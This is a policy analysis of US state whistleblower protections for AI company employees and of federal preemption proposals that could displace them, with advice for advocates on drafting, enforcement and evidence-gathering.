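An enacted whistleblower law can still fail if Congress overrides it or if nobody uses it. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Since 2025, the White House, members of Congress and technology companies have repeatedly pushed for federal preemption of state AI laws. Whistleblower protections have not been their main target, but Congress could easily remove them without specifically intending to.

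### The moratorium, the defence bill and the executive order

In 2025, members of Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

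Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. On 2 December, ten organisations and seven individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any preemption of state AI laws. Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), was one of several. MacKenzie, in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, reports that more than 290 state lawmakers had written a week earlier. He also cites a poll in which people who opposed adding preemption to the defence bill outnumbered supporters three to one. Republicans then dropped the provision, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. It is not known how much the whistleblower groups contributed to that decision.

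President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

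Even so, the administration's pressure has changed what legislators do. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened. In Missouri, an AI liability bill met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in broadband funding. Virginia legislators replaced a plan to license independent AI auditors with a study of the idea, but the Future of Privacy Forum does not link that change to the order.

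States can also weaken laws they have already passed. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, and in May 2026 Governor Polis signed a milder replacement before any court had ruled. Polis had his own doubts about state AI rules, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change. The Colorado law had little to do with whistleblowers, but a state defending a large package of AI rules could offer to change sections that nobody sued over, such as whistleblower protections. Advocates should ask the state attorney general's office to tell them if that becomes likely.

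### What the 2026 bills would displace

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It is unclear whether that phrase covers the whistleblower section of California's SB 53.

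The draft's text gives some reason to think the section would survive. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes its definition of development, which covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as training and evaluating it, and does not mention firing an employee. The sponsors also exempted laws that apply generally, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists labour and workplace protections among them.

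However, SB 53's whistleblower section applies only to frontier developers, so a court might not accept it as a general labour law. Trahan's office also wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and listed whistleblower standards among the matters that belong at the federal level. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent to follow.

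Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. None of the definitions mentions retaliation, and the one on incidents covers reports made by a developer, not an employee's warning about her employer.

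SB 53's rules on internal reporting channels are more exposed to preemption. The FRONTIER Act's transparency area includes telling any "other person" how a company manages catastrophic risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to an employee who has reported a danger. A company could argue that these updates are disclosures the state may no longer require. The argument is weak, but it could delay a case for a year.

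| Proposal | State laws it would block | Whistleblower sections that cover only frontier developers | Federal protection offered in return | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems | Probably blocked | None | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Disputed | For reports of federal AI law violations | Three years |
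| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Bans on retaliation probably survive; parts of the internal channel may not | None | No end date |

All three proposals exempt laws that apply to every industry. Preemption would therefore do the most damage in California, where the general whistleblower law does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. If Congress displaced SB 53's whistleblower section and offered only the June draft's protection, a safety team member in San Francisco could lose her job for reporting that she believes an unreleased model would help someone build a biological weapon. In New York, section 740 of the Labor Law would still protect her, and in Illinois the general whistleblower act would.

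This gives advocates a reason to prefer amending a general whistleblower statute when they can. Adding "substantial and specific danger" to section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would put the protection beyond the reach of all these proposals. But it would give every employer in the state a reason to oppose the bill, and SB 53 passed partly because it affected so few employers.

The federal bills have also changed direction. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep more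 protective ones in force. She has not yet published the full text.

A floor is much better for whistleblowers than a ceiling, but somebody has to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 covers a narrow group of employees and lets them report dangers that break no law. The June draft covered all employees and independent contractors at AI companies, but only for reports of federal violations. Each is stronger for some workers, and a court comparing the two as a whole could go either way. Advocates can avoid the problem by asking for a sentence like this one:

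> Nothing in this Act preempts a State law that protects an individual from retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation of law, that requires an employer to provide a channel for such reports, or that limits agreements restricting those reports.

The wording leaves out "generally applicable", so it would save laws written only for AI companies. The clause on channels counters the argument about monthly updates.

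### The case for one national rule

Industry groups argue for preemption mostly on the basis of cost. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on his own assumptions. Whistleblower rules can account for very little of the estimated savings, since complying with a ban on retaliation costs a company almost nothing.

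Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave a better example of conflicting laws at a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information companies would need to do so. Bans on retaliation do not create this kind of conflict.

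Bullock's argument about expertise is harder to answer. He thinks serious regulation of advanced AI will have to be federal, because no state can match the federal government's staff, legal powers or experience of writing technical rules. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework with only a cursory description of its safety practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more. This also affects whistleblowers, because employees have little to report when their company's framework promises little. The Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these frameworks.

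A national rule could also help workers in states without AI whistleblower laws. An engineer at a frontier developer's office in one of those states has only the state's general whistleblower protection, which usually covers only reports of legal violations. A federal statute could give her the same protection as a colleague in San Francisco. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's HB 286 and opposes broad preemption, said at the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

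None of this requires Congress to cancel state whistleblower rules. Bullock himself thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption was so broad, but said he would support a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. He also called the draft's weak whistleblower section a serious defect. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix that section, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section in the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors had split the draft into many bills, so the section may have ended up in another bill.

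### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Obernolte co-sponsored the House version, according to The Legal 500, so he has worked for both federal whistleblower protection and preemption.

The act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report concerns to a supervisor, a federal regulator or a member of Congress. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. According to Gitau and colleagues, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and would normally have six years to bring a claim, compared with 90 days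 under Michigan's bill. The act would also protect contract testers in California, whom SB 53 leaves out.

The protection for reporting dangers applies only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", a phrase that Gitau and colleagues could not find in any other federal whistleblower law. If a tester warns that a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company holds one meeting and releases the model anyway, its lawyers could argue that the meeting was an appropriate response. The tester would have to prove them wrong before a court considered the retaliation claim. Deleting the phrase would remove this requirement.

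The act's other main gap is that it covers only violations of federal law. Congress has passed few rules for AI developers, while the states have passed many. The act would not protect a researcher who disclosed that her employer had missed New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, unless the incident also posed a danger or broke a federal law. Gitau and colleagues propose covering violations of state AI laws and adding state attorneys general to the officials who can receive reports.

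According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 organisations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in June 2025 to support the bill, which falls under the jurisdiction of his committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Writing to Cassidy made sense because Grassley, though he chairs a powerful committee, could not schedule the bill himself. The signers included Encode and Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, as well as allies of unions and children's groups.

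Fifteen months later, the bill had not passed. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object, but the bill was still pending in November. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Grassley will also lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate. The delay at least gives supporters a chance to correct the text before reintroducing the bill.

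### Trading state laws for federal protection

The December 2025 letter supported Grassley's bill but said that federal whistleblower protection "must never be traded for preemption", mainly because most whistleblower laws protect reports of legal violations. If Congress preempted state AI rules, employees would have no violations of those rules to report, even if their whistleblower protections remained. The letter added that courts in 47 states also forbid firing workers for reporting a breach of state public policy, and that this protection would shrink if Congress overrode those policies.

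The argument was right for the 2025 proposals, which would not have replaced state safety rules with federal ones. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. Suppose an engineer in California finds that her company skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework. Under the moratorium, no state or federal rule would have required the company to keep that promise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would break federal law by skipping the test, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her for reporting it. The act would also make Grassley's bill more useful by giving employees more federal violations to report.

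The letter also relies on Adam Raine's suicide, an example that does not suit state law as well as the signers suggest. An employee's warning about that kind of harm would have fallen far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold, although New York's section 740 might have covered it.

A coalition may still be wise to publicly refuse any trade, because Congress would write the final text, probably late at night in a large bill, and could cut back the whistleblower provisions after the groups had given up their objections. The June draft is a warning because it preempted state laws broadly while protecting only reports of federal violations, a protection Bullock considers nearly redundant in California. Privately, though, it helps to know which trade would leave workers better off. An acceptable one might include Grassley's bill without the "appropriately respond" phrase, federal safety duties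 already in force, and a clause preserving state whistleblower laws.

Timing matters in any such deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act's preemption would start immediately, but the federal auditing system would take years to set up. Whistleblowers would face the same gap if state duties ended before federal regulators had written their rules. Supporters of state laws could ask that each state duty remain in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

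State legislators are useful allies because members of Congress often want to avoid a fight with them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia was among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who wrote on 16 June to oppose the draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court. He won a seat in the Utah Senate and plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, which will show whether the administration still objects.

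### New York asks for reports

A law can also fail if workers do not know about it or do not trust the office that receives their reports. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has done the most to prevent this, issuing an industry-wide alert that invited AI workers to use her office's confidential portal. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) reported the alert on 17 September.

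James acted before the RAISE Act took effect. Mondaq lists the laws her office can already use, including a state data security law and the federal law against computer hacking. An employee who reports that a company stores customers' data carelessly is therefore giving the office a case it can bring now. An employee who reports a legal but dangerous model may be giving it only information, although section 740 can still protect the employee's job.

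Section 740 usually requires workers to tell their employer first. Someone who reads the alert and writes to the portal without having told a manager could lose the section's protection. An advocate could ask James's office to put a sentence about this at the top of the form. It would cost nothing, and it might matter more to the first few whistleblowers than anything else on the page.

The alert may also help people who never file a complaint with James's office. Mondaq's article advises AI companies to check their internal reporting channels, train managers not to retaliate and prepare for investigations. A lawyer who has read such advice is more likely to stop a manager from dismissing someone who raised a concern. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and the office does not appear to have published how many AI complaints it has received.

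### What the first numbers can tell

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have been in force since January 2026 and Connecticut's since October. No lawsuit under either law seems to have become public. That means little in Connecticut after two months and somewhat more in California, although reports to California's attorney general are confidential and a worker who settles a dispute may never file a case.

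OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive in January shows how narrow SB 53 is. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised child-safety concerns, and that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Child-safety concerns would not normally meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would probably need to show that she had reported a breach of law.

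The California attorney general will begin publishing yearly information on covered employees' reports in 2027. If the first publication shows no reports, opponents may say the law wasn't needed, and supporters may say employees were afraid to use it. A zero would prove little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 300 people qualify as covered employees and 2% of them, or six people, see a reportable danger in a year. Perhaps each of the six has a 10% chance of reporting it if the law is failing and a 25% chance if it is working. If they decide independently, the chance of no reports is about 53% under a failing law and 18% under a working one.

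expected reports if the law is failing = 300 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.6

expected reports if the law is working = 300 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1.5

For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none in a year is e raised to minus the expected number. That is e^−0.6 ≈ 55% if the law is failing and e^−1.5 ≈ 22% if it is working. A year with none is about two and a half times as likely under a failing law, so it should worry supporters a little. But even under a working law, more than a fifth of years would have none. Three or four years with none would be much stronger evidence that the law is failing.

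### Helping officials and workers use the law

The usefulness of an employee's report depends on whether the official who reads it can evaluate it. A state lawyer who receives a page of test results on a model's knowledge of toxins may not know whether they are alarming or routine. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year enforcing SB 53. Even the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, has $15 million a year, according to Trahan's office.

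Advocates can help before a real report arrives. One afternoon with the staff who open complaints could go through three invented ones:

- A safety researcher sends test results showing that a model gives better advice on growing a pathogen than its maker has admitted.
- An engineer outside the safety team says that the company does not follow the access controls in its published framework.
- A contract tester says that her agreement forbids her to contact the government.

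For each complaint, the staff decide whether the law protects the person, which office can act, and which outside expert they could call that day without revealing who made the report. The third complaint is the most instructive in California because SB 53 doesn't protect the tester, and the staff need to tell her so before she sends anything more. Groups that offer this training should disclose who funds them and invite an expert who disagrees with them about AI risk, or the office may hesitate to accept the training.

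Workers also need plain-language advice, and the notices companies must post will not reach everyone. A useful guide covers what to do first in each state and what to avoid. In California, someone who is unsure whether she is a covered employee should check whether the company has broken a law she can report, starting with whether it has followed its own framework. In Connecticut, she should know that the new act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so she may have to sue under an older law. Everyone should speak to a lawyer before copying documents. When a law changes, law firms and whistleblower groups can update such a guide in a day.

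### Collecting evidence for the next amendment

Legislators who hear that a definition is too narrow will ask who has suffered from it. Organisations that advise whistleblowers are the only ones likely to know, because people whom the law excludes rarely sue and never appear in the attorney general's report. They can keep a simple record of every enquiry, without names or company details that would identify anyone. An invented entry might look like this:

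| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| State and month | California, March 2027 |
| Kind of worker | Contract tester, placed by a staffing agency |
| Concern | Danger that breaks no law |
| Clause that excluded her | "Covered employee" |
| What she did | Did not report |
| What would have helped | Protection for contractors |

Twenty such entries would help a sponsor more than another general argument about contractors. The organisation should state in its summary that they don't show how common the problem is, since people who contact a support group are not typical. It should also count cases that weaken the argument for the law, such as an employee who had no safety concern and wanted protection from a poor review. Business groups will raise that possibility anyway, and a sponsor will trust the other figures more if the record includes such cases.

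The entries should go to the officials who will review these laws each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Advocates can also show the record to members of Congress, who will soon be deciding which state protections to keep. A few documented cases of workers protected by SB 53 would be the best argument for keeping it.
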